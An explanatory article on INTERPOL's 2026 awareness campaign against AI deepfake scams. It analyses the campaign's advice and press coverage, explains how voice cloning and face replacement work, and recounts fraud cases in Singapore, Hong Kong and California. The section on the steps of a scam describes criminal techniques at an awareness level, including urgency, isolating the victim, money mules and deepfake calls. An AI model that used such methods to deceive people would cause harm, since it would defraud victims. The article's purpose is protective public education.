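# INTERPOL's October 2026 public awareness campaign on AI deepfake scams

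## What INTERPOL launched on 19 October 2026

On 19 October 2026 INTERPOL, the international police organisation, launched a public awareness campaign about scams that use artificial intelligence (AI) to copy a person's face or voice. It announced the campaign, which features three short AI-generated videos, from Singapore. *Palabra segura contra deepfakes* (Cámara Ríos, 2026), an article on the Mexican news site La Verdad Noticias, gives the slogan as "Wait. Validate. Don't take the bait". INTERPOL (2026) said in its press release that such copying no longer takes much skill or money, that criminals, once a threat mainly to public figures, increasingly target private citizens, and that the public still understands little about how the crime works.

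INTERPOL, through which national police forces cooperate, has 196 member countries, according to its *Spotlight Cybercrime Innovation*. Its investigators work from a headquarters in Lyon and a base in Singapore, the Irish news site The Journal reported. Its staff share intelligence, prepare training and coordinate operations, while police in the member countries make the arrests. Operation Serengeti 2.0, a 2025 action against cybercrime across Africa, was typical. INTERPOL coordinated it from Singapore, and national authorities arrested 1,209 people and recovered more than $97 million, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Public campaigns partly follow the same pattern. Police in Cyprus issued a warning as part of this campaign on launch day, Cyprus Mail's *Police warn of AI deepfake scams as relatives, friends impersonated* (2026) reported.

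The campaign's main spokesman is Toshinobu Yasuhira, an officer on secondment from Japan's National Police Agency who directs INTERPOL's Innovation Centre in Singapore. The centre studies new technology for police forces and has four laboratories, which deal with the responsible use of AI, threats in cyberspace, digital forensics (recovering evidence from phones, drones and ships' equipment) and forecasting. The October campaign is aimed at people who might receive a scam call, but most of what the centre produces is for police officers. Its report *Beyond Illusions*, for instance, introduces law enforcement agencies to AI-generated media and sets out what they need to investigate it. Yasuhira also wrote the foreword to INTERPOL's *Forged Realities*, a study from its Project SynthWave.

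### Synthetic media, deepfakes and scams

INTERPOL's release uses "synthetic media" and "deepfakes" interchangeably. Distinguishing them is useful because one of the campaign's examples may not involve a deepfake.

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that AI has wholly or partly generated or altered. A deepfake is a synthetic image, audio or video that resembles a real person, thing or event and would falsely appear authentic. An email written by a chatbot is synthetic media, but it isn't a deepfake. A lifelike portrait of a woman who does not exist isn't one either, because there is no real woman for it to resemble. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person, and making one requires a recording of that person.

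A deepfake scam is a fraud in which a deepfake helps persuade the victim to hand over money or information. A scammer who uses a cloned voice on the telephone still needs a story, such as an accident, an arrest or a payment that has to go out today, and the story may persuade the victim more than the voice does.

An impersonation scam is any fraud in which the criminal poses as someone the victim knows or trusts, with or without AI. Some scammers pose as INTERPOL itself. On a page warning about the misuse of its name, INTERPOL describes fake messages that carry the name and photograph of its Secretary General. To frighten recipients into paying, some of these messages claim that they are subject to a Red Notice, a request to police worldwide to find a person and hold them pending extradition. A scammer can produce such messages without AI, using a genuine photograph and a word processor.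 A video call that used AI to imitate the Secretary General's face and voice would be both an impersonation scam and a deepfake scam.

So the two categories overlap, and it can be hard to tell which one a case belongs to. A mother who has paid a "son" over the telephone may not know whether she heard a voice clone or an actor, whom she might have mistaken for her son because the line was bad and she was upset. Counts of impersonation scams therefore cannot be used as counts of deepfake scams.

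### The videos and the three situations

In its release, INTERPOL describes the videos as short, AI-generated depictions of how criminals can use deepfakes in scams. Using AI to make the videos is part of the message, because a viewer who finds the footage convincing has seen roughly what a scammer with similar tools could send.

The video is limited as a demonstration, though. Viewers can judge whether a face looks human, but they can judge whether it looks like a particular person only if they know that person, and deepfake scams depend on that resemblance. A video made for the whole world can't show a viewer her own brother asking for money, and a lifelike stranger is probably a weaker warning.

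The release also describes three situations in which a member of the public might encounter this kind of crime. In all three, the scammer is after money or sensitive personal information. INTERPOL presents them as illustrations rather than as summaries of the videos, so matching each situation to a video would be a guess.

One is a video call from a supposed colleague who asks for a bank transfer. The criminal has to imitate both a face and a voice, and the victim has the authority to move money, quite possibly an employer's. The victim may handle such requests every week, but can usually reach the real colleague through the company directory.

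Another scam is a call that imitates a family member in trouble. An imitated voice may be enough, and the criminal relies on fear and urgency. Again, the person being imitated is real, and the victim very likely already has their number.

The campaign's advice to slow down and check with the real person works well when the scammer poses as a colleague or relative, but poorly in the remaining situation, a seemingly genuine online relationship, unless checking includes something like insisting on a meeting in person. The victim has typically never met the other person, who may not exist. INTERPOL notes that current tools can create "hyper realistic avatars with human-like language skills" as well as copies of real people. An invented partner is synthetic media but not, strictly, a deepfake. A father can phone his daughter to find out whether she is really in a police station, but someone in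 love with an avatar has only the avatar's number. Slowing down also helps less because the scammer doesn't rely mainly on speed, and the relationship can run for weeks before anyone mentions money.

INTERPOL lists a wider range of crimes that now reach private citizens: investment scams, impersonation, romance scams, sextortion (a threat to publish intimate images unless the victim pays), deepfake pornography and disinformation. Several of these are not scams in the sense above. Deepfake pornography, for example, harms the person it depicts even if every viewer knows the images are fake, and that person could not prevent it by being careful on the telephone. The campaign's advice applies to the crimes in which a criminal has to persuade somebody to do something.

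### Yasuhira's statement

For the launch, Yasuhira made a statement about red flags, the visible or audible signs that a message or call is fraudulent. The North Africa Post's *INTERPOL Warns Against AI Deepfake Scams* (2026) quotes him as saying that "AI is erasing the tell-tale signs of a scam". He said that signs such as spelling mistakes, branding inconsistencies and clumsy formatting were "fast becoming a thing of the past".

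All of his examples come from written messages. A misspelt word or a logo in the wrong shade of blue gives away a fake email from a bank. Neither has anything to do with a fake face on a video call, where the signs to look for would be things like a blurred edge around the jaw or an odd rhythm in the speech. The two sorts of red flag could disappear at different speeds, because they depend on different abilities. A scammer with a chatbot can write flawless Spanish or German without being able to imitate anybody's voice. INTERPOL's release runs these abilities together when it credits "generative AI applications and the large language models that power them" with both human-like language and convincing copies of real people. (Large language models are systems that learn from huge collections of text to produce more of it.)

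For written messages, Yasuhira's claim is in line with what his colleagues had already seen. Stephanie Baroud, a criminal intelligence analyst who works on human trafficking at INTERPOL in Lyon, made a similar point in February 2026 about advertisements that promise jobs. The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) quotes her as saying that analysts used to find informative "red flags, mistakes" in these advertisements. This is an experienced analyst's impression rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because chatbots can easily correct prose. For faces and voices, the claim needs separate evidence from tests of how often people can tell real recordings from fake ones.

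Yasuhira added, The North Africa Post also reports, that such a scam can catch people of any age, in any part of the world and in any line of work. That is hard to dispute, though it does not mean that everyone runs the same risk. The warning may still be useful, because people who think fraud happens only to the elderly or the gullible have little reason to watch a video about it. INTERPOL addressed its campaign to everybody, whereas a campaign that took the risk to be uneven might concentrate on groups such as accounts departments or grandparents.

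He described the purpose of INTERPOL's work as giving police and the public what they need to "recognize these threats and act before the damage is done". This is in some tension with his remark about red flags, because people can't recognise the threat by its flaws if those flaws are vanishing. They can still recognise the pattern of the request, in which someone they trust asks for money or information, often in a hurry, through a channel that doesn't verify who is calling. The slogan makes most sense on this reading, because people can follow it without deciding whether a voice is fake.

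### What INTERPOL advises

The slogan gives two instructions, "wait" and "validate", and "don't take the bait" describes the result of following them. According to Cámara Ríos, INTERPOL warns that criminals exploit urgent situations, family emergencies and requests for bank transfers to pressure victims into giving up money or personal information. Waiting relieves some of that pressure. Validating means checking whether the person and the request are genuine before acting.

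"Validate" leaves the method open. INTERPOL was a little more specific in "Think Twice", a two-week campaign in December 2024 that encouraged people to pause for thought, verify in person and be careful with suspicious links. Verifying in person is slow and often impractical when a relative is supposedly stranded abroad, but it is about the only method that would expose an invented online partner.

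INTERPOL also has standing advice about scammers who impersonate it. It never contacts members of the public directly, demands money from them or asks for their bank details, so an email that claims to come from INTERPOL is always a scam. Unlike the advice to "validate", this rule doesn't require the recipient to check anything, because INTERPOL has already said that it doesn't send such messages. The rule can work for an institution but not for a family, since sons and daughters do sometimes ring to ask for money.

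It is uncertain whether INTERPOL's campaign recommends a safe word, which is a secret word, phrase or question that relatives or friends agree on beforehand and use to check that a caller is who they say they are. Cámara Ríos states plainly that it does, but that article is the only source for the claim. The attribution may well be right, because a safe word is a natural way to follow the instruction to validate, and Cámara Ríos had the English wording of the slogan and a link to the release. The North Africa Post, which follows the release closely and quotes Yasuhira at some length, doesn't mention a safe word, but this is weak evidence against the claim because it leaves out the slogan too.

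Another reason for caution is that other writers were adding their own advice to the slogan. On the day of the launch, CaraComp's *Deepfake voice scam news today* (2026), an article on the website of a company that sells face-recognition software, told readers to hang up and then reach the supposed caller on a number or channel they already knew to be that person's. This call-back is a sensible reading of "validate", but the article gives it as the company's own answer to a reader's question. Because the headline description invokes INTERPOL's warning, a hurried reader could easily take the answer for INTERPOL's wording. The safe word could have been misattributed in the same way. On present evidence, waiting and validating are INTERPOL's advice, and the safe word is advice that La Verdad Noticias attributes to INTERPOL.

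### The argument behind the campaign

INTERPOL did not set out its case as a formal argument, but the release, the slogan and Yasuhira's statement fit together as one. It has six premises:

1. Copying a real person's face or voice now takes little skill, money or source material.
2. The red flags that used to give scams away are disappearing.
3. Criminals now target private citizens, and no longer mainly public figures.
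4. The public understands little about how criminals use deepfakes.
5. Pausing and checking defeats the scam.
6. A campaign can get people to pause and check.

If all six premises are true, a campaign like this one should prevent some losses. INTERPOL explicitly states the premises about cloning, red flags, targets and public understanding. It implies the other two, one through the slogan and one through the decision to run a campaign.

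Some of the campaign's premises are vague. For example, INTERPOL says that a convincing copy needs only "a small amount of content found online", which could mean a few seconds of speech or half an hour. Someone who has posted one holiday video is exposed if a few seconds are enough, but probably not if it takes half an hour.

The premise about private citizens may mean that criminals now copy the faces and voices of ordinary people, or that ordinary people are now the ones who lose money. Some scams fit only the second meaning, such as an investment scam in which a private citizen loses savings because of a fake video of a famous businessman. An increase in scams of that type would support the premise in the second sense, but it would not be evidence that criminals are impersonating more daughters and colleagues, which is what the campaign warns about.

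INTERPOL's advice would still be sound if it had exaggerated how easy cloning is, or if deepfake scams turned out to be rare, because calling a relative back exposes an impostor whether or not the impostor used AI. But the case for a campaign about deepfakes in particular would be weaker, since the same effort could have gone into warning about impersonation scams in general. The advice depends more on the premise that people can't rely on red flags. If they could still reliably hear or see that a clone was fake, INTERPOL could teach them the signs and would have less need to ask them to interrupt a call from a frightened relative.

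The campaign depends on the premises about checking and about changing behaviour, however good or bad the technology is. Low public understanding doesn't establish either premise. It means people have something to learn, but someone can know what a voice clone is and still pay when the caller is crying and sounds like their son.

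## How the campaign arose and how police and press passed it on

Before it launched the October campaign, INTERPOL had been working on synthetic media for more than two years, mostly to help police officers. Several of the campaign's premises first appeared in that work, sometimes in a weaker form or for a different purpose.

### From *Beyond Illusions* to *Forged Realities*

*Beyond Illusions*, the introductory paper for law enforcement agencies, came out in June 2024. Project SynthWave followed in March 2025, with funding from the Japanese government. According to INTERPOL's public page on the project, the aim was to help police in nine Southeast Asian countries detect synthetic media and counter its criminal use. The countries were Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam.

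INTERPOL planned to start with a meeting where the nine countries would compare experiences, followed by a research study and a forum of experts. It would then use the results to write guidelines on detecting and handling synthetic media. It also wanted protocols for authenticating digital evidence, since deepfakes can appear in court cases as well as in scams. Another INTERPOL paper, *False Facades*, covers detection policy. Little of this would help someone without detection software who is on the phone with a supposed relative.

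*Forged Realities* was the project's study of Southeast Asia. INTERPOL gathered material for it during 2025 through interviews, visits and questionnaires, mostly with police. INTERPOL put the study on its public website, although the study's disclaimer restricts its use to law enforcement.

In the study, INTERPOL concluded that public awareness of synthetic media is limited, so victims may not recognise that criminals have used it against them. This is the closest precedent for the campaign's claim that public understanding is low. But INTERPOL had consulted police and outside experts without surveying the public. It also gave two other possible reasons why police record so few cases: police file these crimes under broader headings, and officers may not understand the technology well enough to register a complaint properly.

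The study also addressed a different problem from the campaign's. A woman who realises the next morning that she heard a voice clone can report it and improve the police's figures, but she has already paid. The campaign is meant to make her suspicious while the caller is still on the line. People might become much better at recognising a clone afterwards without becoming much better at suspecting one during the call.

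*Forged Realities* also complicates the premise that criminals have moved from impersonating public figures to impersonating private citizens. When INTERPOL asked Southeast Asian police about synthetic media threats, they mentioned impersonation of public figures most often, followed by impersonation of civilians. This doesn't contradict the campaign, because the balance may have shifted in the following year, and how often police mention a threat doesn't show how often the crime occurs. But the study better supports the claim that ordinary people lose money to deepfakes than the claim that criminals now mainly impersonate them.

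The premise that copying is cheap and easy has a precedent on INTERPOL's public page for its follow-up project, *Project SynthWave PLUS*, where the organisation wrote that generative AI tools lower the technical barriers to producing malicious content. INTERPOL's predictions had become more cautious by then. On the page for the first project, it cited a prediction that most digital content would soon be synthetic and "indistinguishable from real content". On the later page, it expected only that a significant proportion of online information would be AI-generated in the coming years, and it dropped the remark about telling real from fake. Yasuhira's statement at the launch that red flags are fast disappearing is closer to the earlier page.

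### Is the campaign part of SynthWave PLUS?

Project SynthWave PLUS runs from March 2026 to February 2027, with the same donor and the same nine countries. Its listed activities include research, training for police, cooperation with industry and universities, and raising awareness of synthetic media and the threats it poses. In April, *Innovation Snapshots* (2026), the newsletter of INTERPOL's Innovation Centre, specifically listed "awareness-raising campaigns" among the project's activities.

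The October campaign may be one of these, since the subject matches, the dates fit, and Yasuhira's centre runs the project. But INTERPOL doesn't mention the campaign on the project's page or name the project in the release that introduced the campaign. The project also exists to support law enforcement, so some of its awareness-raising may be briefings for officers. Its partners are all in Southeast Asia, whereas INTERPOL addressed the campaign to the public worldwide.

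The campaign probably draws on SynthWave PLUS's research and may formally be part of the project, but INTERPOL has not established the link. The link would matter mainly for funding and follow-up, because if the campaign is part of SynthWave PLUS, Japan is paying for it and the project is due to end only four months after the launch.

### What is new compared with INTERPOL's earlier campaigns

INTERPOL regularly runs campaigns about major forms of cybercrime, according to the *Awareness campaigns* page on its website. One of them, #YouMayBeNext, began in 2022 and dealt with digital extortion. Like the October 2026 campaign, it was launched from Singapore. In *New campaign highlights digital extortion threats and how to keep safe*, INTERPOL presented it as a reminder that cyberattacks can happen to everyone, at any time. Yasuhira made much the same point in 2026, saying that anyone can fall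 victim.

#YouMayBeNext covered rather different crimes, though. Apart from sextortion, it dealt with ransomware, which is software that typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. Technical precautions such as backups can limit the damage from ransomware, but they don't protect a father who mistakes a deepfake for his son.

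Think Twice, which ran from 3 to 19 December 2024, was closer to the October campaign in subject, format and advice. INTERPOL's short videos warned about five threats: ransomware, other malicious software, phishing (messages that trick people into revealing information or opening harmful links), generative AI scams, and romance baiting. They advised people to pause for thought and verify in person, almost two years before the similar "Wait. Validate" message.

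The October campaign covers only generative AI scams, which were one of five topics in Think Twice. In 2024 INTERPOL listed AI scams and romance baiting as separate threats, but in 2026 it gave a seemingly genuine online relationship as an example of what an AI scam may look like. The newer approach treats AI as a tool that criminals can add to older frauds, which is probably more accurate but makes it harder to say which frauds the campaign is about.

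Making the videos with AI also appears to be new. The advice changed slightly, as the new slogan leaves out Think Twice's warning about suspicious links, which is useful against phishing but not against a telephone call. #YouMayBeNext had a hashtag that people could repeat on social media. For the October campaign, INTERPOL embedded a YouTube video in its press release, and at least one national police force passed the warning on.

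INTERPOL also relied less on numbers to introduce the new campaign. The Think Twice release opened with figures, including a 70 per cent rise in ransomware attacks over the previous year. In October, INTERPOL described deepfake scams as a growing risk without a comparable figure. These scams are harder to count than the attempted attacks that network security companies record, because a deepfake scam often leaves no trace except the victim's memory of a call.

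*Forged Realities* describes several public warnings about deepfakes that national authorities issued before the campaign. In 2022, for instance, Thai police warned that "call centre" gangs were using publicly available footage of officers to make deepfakes, so that victims would think the police were video-calling them.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has gone further and taught the public three steps: assess the message, analyse the sound and pictures, and authenticate the content using tools. INTERPOL's slogan has no equivalent of the second step, which asks people to examine the recording itself. If Yasuhira is right about red flags, that step should become less and less useful. Singaporeans who see both campaigns get compatible advice about checking the message but different signals about whether examining the recording is worthwhile.

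### Police in Cyprus and Sri Lanka

Cyprus police joined INTERPOL's campaign on launch day. By 2 p.m. local time, the Cyprus News Agency (ΚΥΠΕ) had reported their notice in *Προσοχή στις ηλεκτρονικές απάτες συστήνει η Αστυνομία* ("Police advise caution over electronic scams", 2026). The police asked the public to be particularly careful about new forms of electronic fraud in which criminals use AI to create or alter images, video and sound to obtain money or personal information.

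A call for particular care is less useful advice than "Wait. Validate" because it doesn't tell people what to do when the phone rings. But the notice did explain the crime in ordinary words, and it opened without the term "deepfake". Cyprus Mail made the warning more concrete for English-speaking readers by telling them that criminals were mimicking the faces and voices of loved ones and colleagues.

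The timing of the notice and its reference to taking part suggest that INTERPOL had arranged it with the Cypriot force beforehand. Other forces may have received the same invitation, but Cyprus is the only confirmed participant. Police often issue such warnings in a local language on social media, so further notices could easily have gone unnoticed abroad. The Philippine cybercrime centre, for example, uses its Facebook page to tell people about deepfake crimes and debunk fake videos. The lack of other confirmed participants is therefore only weak evidence that few forces took part.

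Sri Lanka's part in the campaign is less certain. On 24 October, CaraComp's *Deepfake Attack* (2026) summarised a report in Sri Lanka's Daily Mirror about a new police warning. The police said criminals could use photographs or a short voice clip from social media to impersonate a relative or friend and press the victim to send money or reveal banking details. The warning clearly resembles INTERPOL's message, and CaraComp mentioned INTERPOL's concern about AI fraud in the same article. But it presented the two as parallel warnings and did not say that Sri Lanka's police were taking part in the campaign.

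Sri Lankan authorities also had their own reasons to issue a warning. In June, the country's computer emergency team warned about deepfake videos promoting financial scams, as Daily FT reported in *SLCERT warns of AI deepfake investment scams*. On 11 October, eight days before INTERPOL's launch, the police warned sellers about fraudsters using AI to fake payment receipts, according to Lanka Newspapers' *Sri Lanka Police Sound Alarm Over AI-Generated Fake Payment Receipt Fraud* (2026). Another warning later that month would therefore be unsurprising even without INTERPOL's campaign. The campaign may have influenced its timing or wording, but no connection has been established, so it shouldn't count as a second case of a country passing on the campaign.

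### How press coverage changed the message

Even articles that stayed close to the release altered it slightly. INTERPOL had offered its three situations as examples of what a scam "may look like", but The North Africa Post presented them as what scammers do with generative AI. INTERPOL had encouraged that reading by stating under its own headline that scammers exploit generative AI to mimic friends, colleagues and loved ones. Still, a reader of the article could reasonably conclude that INTERPOL was reporting three common types of case.

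The North Africa Post also left out INTERPOL's sentence about hyper-realistic avatars but kept the claim that AI can copy a real person. This omission makes the threat look more like impersonation of people the victim already knows, and it is harder to see why an online relationship belongs on the list.

La Verdad Noticias changed the emphasis much more. Cámara Ríos put the safe word in the headline and wrote just below it that INTERPOL suggests a secret phrase if a relative urgently asks for money by telephone. He explained how to create a safe word before what to do during a suspicious call, and quoted the slogan, in Spanish and English, further down. His attribution of the safe word to INTERPOL remains unconfirmed, and even if it is correct, he presented one method of checking as the main news.

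This is an understandable choice for a journalist, because "validate" is abstract and readers can easily agree on a safe word. But readers can follow INTERPOL's slogan whenever a request arrives, including one from a colleague, while a family safe word works only if they have agreed on one beforehand. An employee who read only the headline might have nothing to use when a supposed finance director appears on a video call. Cámara Ríos did add a section on what to do after paying, which is useful to readers who see the advice about waiting too late.

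On launch day, CaraComp published an article about INTERPOL's warning under a headline that included the claim "77% lost money to voice scams". INTERPOL had given no such figure when it described the threat, and none appears in The North Africa Post's retelling. The headline also doesn't make clear who the 77 per cent are. The article's web address refers to 77 per cent of "targets", a much smaller group than the general public, which might mean everyone who received a call or only those who recognised it as a scam. A hurried reader could conclude that INTERPOL had found that most people lose money to cloned voices.

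CaraComp has a commercial reason to make the threat look large, since it links to its photo-comparison service in these articles. But its practical advice was sensible. In the article about Sri Lanka, it told readers that pausing would help them more at home than detection software would.

The safe word advice also spread without INTERPOL's name attached. On 24 October, the American business magazine Fortune featured it in the headline of *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026). The headline and summary credit the idea to a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion. The article appeared too late to explain the headline in La Verdad Noticias, but it shows that the same advice was reaching the public from other sources within a week of the launch. If more families adopted safe words that autumn, it would be very hard to tell how many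 did so because of INTERPOL.

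## How a cloned face or voice is used in a scam

INTERPOL's first premise is that copying a real person's face or voice now takes little skill, money or source material. Research published in 2026 largely supports this for voices. There is less evidence for faces, although several police investigations suggest that fairly crude video can be enough for a scam.

### How software clones a voice

Most of the work in voice cloning happens before anyone chooses a voice to copy. A developer trains a model on recordings of a huge number of speakers, and the model learns how speech relates to text and how voices differ. This training is expensive, but the developer does it only once. A user then supplies a short sample of a particular voice, and the model generates new speech to match.

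The *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. It was trained on 6.1 million hours of speech, or about 700 years of audio. A separate program reduces the sample to 192 numbers describing the voice, which the model uses to say any text in that voice. The model can also work directly from the recording, which preserves more of the speaker's rhythm but also reproduces the conditions of the recording. With everyday recordings, the 192 numbers gave a much closer match, scoring 77 on a 100-point similarity scale against 58 for the direct method.

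For voices, INTERPOL's "small amount of content" can be a few seconds. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) presents a freely available model that clones a voice from three seconds of speech. Arshad reported in Fortune that the security company McAfee also found that three seconds was enough for what it called an 85 per cent match. One holiday video in which a person speaks can therefore provide enough audio to clone their voice.

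The sample doesn't have to be clear, either. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports that clones made from real recordings with background noise, echo or unclear speech still scored between 74 and 77 for similarity. *X-Voice* (2026) describes a model that needs no transcript of the sample and can make the cloned voice speak 30 languages.

In 2025, Consumer Reports tested six popular voice-cloning products, and its researchers easily cloned a voice from public audio with four of them. According to Arshad, those four relied on users ticking a box to say they had the right to copy the voice.

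However, a high similarity score doesn't mean that a clone would convince a listener. In Clark and colleagues' tests, the clones scored 81 on average, while other genuine recordings of the same speakers scored 74. A clone can't be more like a person than that person is, so the clones probably scored higher because each imitated one particular sample, while real people sound different from one recording to the next. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-TTS against three other systems and found that automatic measures ranked them differently than human listeners did.

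Baroudi and colleagues also compared different kinds of speech: reading aloud, meetings, emotional speech and air traffic control. The kind of speech accounted for four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of system, so a good result for calm reading is weak evidence of how well a model can imitate a terrified daughter. Qwen3-TTS was the most intelligible but lagged on prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. But a mother listening to sobs on a telephone would have trouble noticing odd prosody.

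### Live conversation

A phone call is harder to fake than a recorded message because the supposed relative may have to reply. One way to do it is voice conversion, in which software changes a person's voice as they speak. *X-VC* (2026) presents a system that does this on a continuous stream of sound. The software doesn't have to generate replies, but the impostor still has to know what to say.

A scammer can instead let AI hold the conversation in the cloned voice. According to *PersonaPlex* (2026), earlier systems that could listen and speak at the same time had fixed voices. The paper introduces a model that can hold a live conversation in a cloned voice. *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (2026) describes an openly available model that can also do this, using a few seconds of audio to clone the voice and responding with a delay of less than a second.

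Longer delays remain common when the AI has to do more than chat. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested voice agents on tasks that required them to use other software. The agents took about 4 to 10 seconds to complete a task, and one interrupted users almost half the time. These results probably overstate the delays in a scam call, where an AI posing as someone's son only has to cry and ask for money and doesn't need to look anything up. A more lasting limitation is that a voice cloned from three seconds of speech comes with none of the son's memories.

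### How software replaces a face

Face replacement works similarly. A model trained on many faces learns to separate a person's identity from the face's movements, such as turning, blinking or forming a word. Software can then draw the impersonated person's face with the impostor's movements, one frame at a time.

With recorded video, criminals can take as long as they like and discard poor attempts. They can also start from genuine footage of the target and alter only the mouth, or dub false speech over the footage. A live call is more demanding because, at 25 frames a second, the software has only a twenty-fifth of a second to produce each frame.

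A live deepfake can still convince ordinary viewers. News On Japan's *AI Deepfakes Behind Fake Police Scams* describes a demonstration, supervised by the security company Trend Micro, in which a television announcer seemed to be speaking until the camera view widened to show that the speaker was a different man. The false face followed his head and reproduced his blinking and mouth movements in real time.

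How much source material a cloned face requires is less clear. News On Japan doesn't report how many pictures of the announcer the software used. The amount matters mainly for private citizens, who may have only a few photographs online, because plenty of footage of ministers and heads of large companies is already public. INTERPOL's claim is therefore better supported for ordinary people's voices than for their faces.

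Criminals can buy deepfake software instead of building it. In 2024 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime identified more than ten providers selling it specifically to criminal groups in Southeast Asia, according to The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech*.

### Are these tools large language models?

INTERPOL's claim that large language models power these tools is correct for the text of a scam. These models can write the first message, translate it and suggest replies.

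*T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) explains that many voice-cloning systems convert sound into a sequence of small units called tokens. The model then predicts sound tokens much as a language model predicts text. T5Gemma-TTS was itself built from a large language model that had already learned from text in many languages. X-Voice instead gradually turns random noise into speech, and face replacement generally depends on models trained on images. A scammer may therefore combine several models, or use a voice model to read out a script that a person wrote.

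### The steps of the scam

ABA Banking Journal (2026) summarizes testimony by Paul Benda, who is responsible for fraud policy at the American Bankers Association, as saying that artificial intelligence "isn't replacing scams, but industrializing them". Most steps in a typical scam predate deepfakes, which supports his view.

The criminal begins by choosing a target. Fraudsters have long looked for employees who can authorise payments, and messaged thousands of strangers to see who replies. AI could make this research faster. INTERPOL (2026) warned in its March assessment of financial fraud that AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on their own, can plan and run a whole fraud from reconnaissance to ransom demand. There is no evidence of that much automation in the cases below.

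AI has changed the next step, gathering material, more than any other. Fraudsters once needed facts about the person they were impersonating, such as a job title or a child's name, and perhaps a photograph. Now a recording of that person speaking on any subject is also useful.

Scammers still make contact mostly by older methods, such as email, text messages, WhatsApp and ordinary phone calls, often with a stolen profile picture. AI helps with the wording. For example, scammers can use it to generate and translate scripts for romance scams, according to INTERPOL's *Forged Realities*.

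The criminal then uses urgency and secrecy, which are also old techniques. In one fake police call in Japan, a supposed investigator told a woman not to discuss the case with family, friends, colleagues or neighbours. When she asked about a lawyer, he discouraged her from contacting one. Police suspect that AI altered the man's face, but the instruction would have isolated her even without a deepfake. She grew suspicious after more than an hour and ended the call without losing money. A deepfake adds apparent proof at this stage, when the victim might start to doubt the story.

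Victims usually pay into a bank account controlled by the gang, by cash transfer or through a fake investment site. Gangs can also use AI at this stage in ways the victim never sees. INTERPOL describes a Vietnamese ring that used AI-generated identities to get around banks' checks and laundered an estimated US$39 million in seven months.

Two company frauds in Singapore show how much criminals can steal with older methods. In September 2024, an investment banking firm transferred money after receiving a text message and an email from someone posing as a chief executive. Police intercepted more than US$5 million of it, according to the Singapore Police Force (2024). In April 2026, someone posing as a chairman called the head of another firm on WhatsApp and told him to arrange funding for an acquisition. The firm sent US$36.3 million in five days, a larger loss than in any of the deepfake cases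 against companies below. Fintech News Singapore describes this as business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a boss or business partner, and not as a deepfake case. The caller may have used a voice clone, but no reported detail confirms it.

### The workplace: Singapore in 2025 and Arup in 2024

INTERPOL's example of a colleague on a video call closely resembles a case described in the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025). On 24 March 2025 the finance director of a multinational company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as its chief financial officer. The message invited him to a video conference about restructuring the regional business and told him to contact a partner at a law firm. A supposed lawyer then called him, stressed confidentiality and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement.

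The next day the scammers told him that the conference had been moved up and would start immediately. On Zoom he saw what looked like the chief executive and others. On 26 March he transferred more than US$499,000 of the company's money, following instructions he received during and after the call. The receiving account belonged to a money mule, someone whose account criminals use to move stolen funds, and most of the money went on to Hong Kong.

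The scammers exposed the fraud on 27 March by asking for another US$1.4 million. The director alerted his bank, which contacted the police. By the following day, the Hong Kong authorities had frozen the money there. Singapore police seized the remainder, a little over US$5,000, in the local account.

The police say the scammers used deepfake technology to impersonate the chief executive, but they don't explain how they established this or whether the false executive could answer questions. INTERPOL's *Forged Realities* says the scammers also used deepfakes to impersonate the lawyer. The police describe the lawyer only as a caller and correspondent, and a scammer wouldn't need a clone to play a lawyer the victim has never met.

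In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The South China Morning Post reported that the employee was suspicious at first but joined a group video call in which everyone else on screen was a deepfake. The employee then sent about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in 15 transfers.

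Police concluded that the scammers had made the meeting video in advance from public footage and did not interact with the employee during the meeting. According to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*, Hong Kong's security chief said that the fraudster gave instructions and then ended the meeting on a pretext. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that police heard about the case on 29 January, after the transfers had taken place. The employee discovered the fraud by checking with the head office in Britain.

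The evidence that the scammers used AI is relatively good. The police described how they had made the fakes, and an Arup spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2024) that "fake voices and images were used". The case also suggests that a video scam can work without advanced live technology. Employees are used to listening while senior people talk in meetings, so a recording can pass for a live meeting.

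### The family: a false kidnapping in California

Arshad's October 2026 article retold the experience of Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California. Her own more detailed account, *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026), which she submitted to a US Senate committee, begins with a call from an unknown number at 10:22 on 14 May. A man said he had her daughter and asked whether she had panic attacks. Del Mastro then heard crying and an apology in a voice she was certain was her daughter's.

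The man returned to the line and said the daughter had witnessed a drug deal. He threatened to sell the daughter and demanded $20,000. He kept Del Mastro on the phone for the next five and a half hours. He told her to keep it charged, and he listened while she went from shop to shop. When she said she didn't have the money, he settled for smaller sums. She sent $2,000 and then $500 to Mexico. Her husband, who had joined her after she locked her keys in the car, sent $1,700 and later $1,200, for a total of $5,400.

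About four hours into the call, Del Mastro heard the voice again, saying it was sorry and that it loved her. The man finally claimed to have released her daughter at a shop. Del Mastro couldn't find her there, so she rang her daughter and learned that she was at work.

The evidence that the caller used AI is mainly that Del Mastro recognised the voice, though headlines treated it as a fact. Quigley (2026) reported in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* that local police were investigating, and quoted Erin West, an anti-scam campaigner, who said that criminals could clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. That makes a clone possible without showing that this caller used one. Good Morning America more cautiously called the use of AI suspected.

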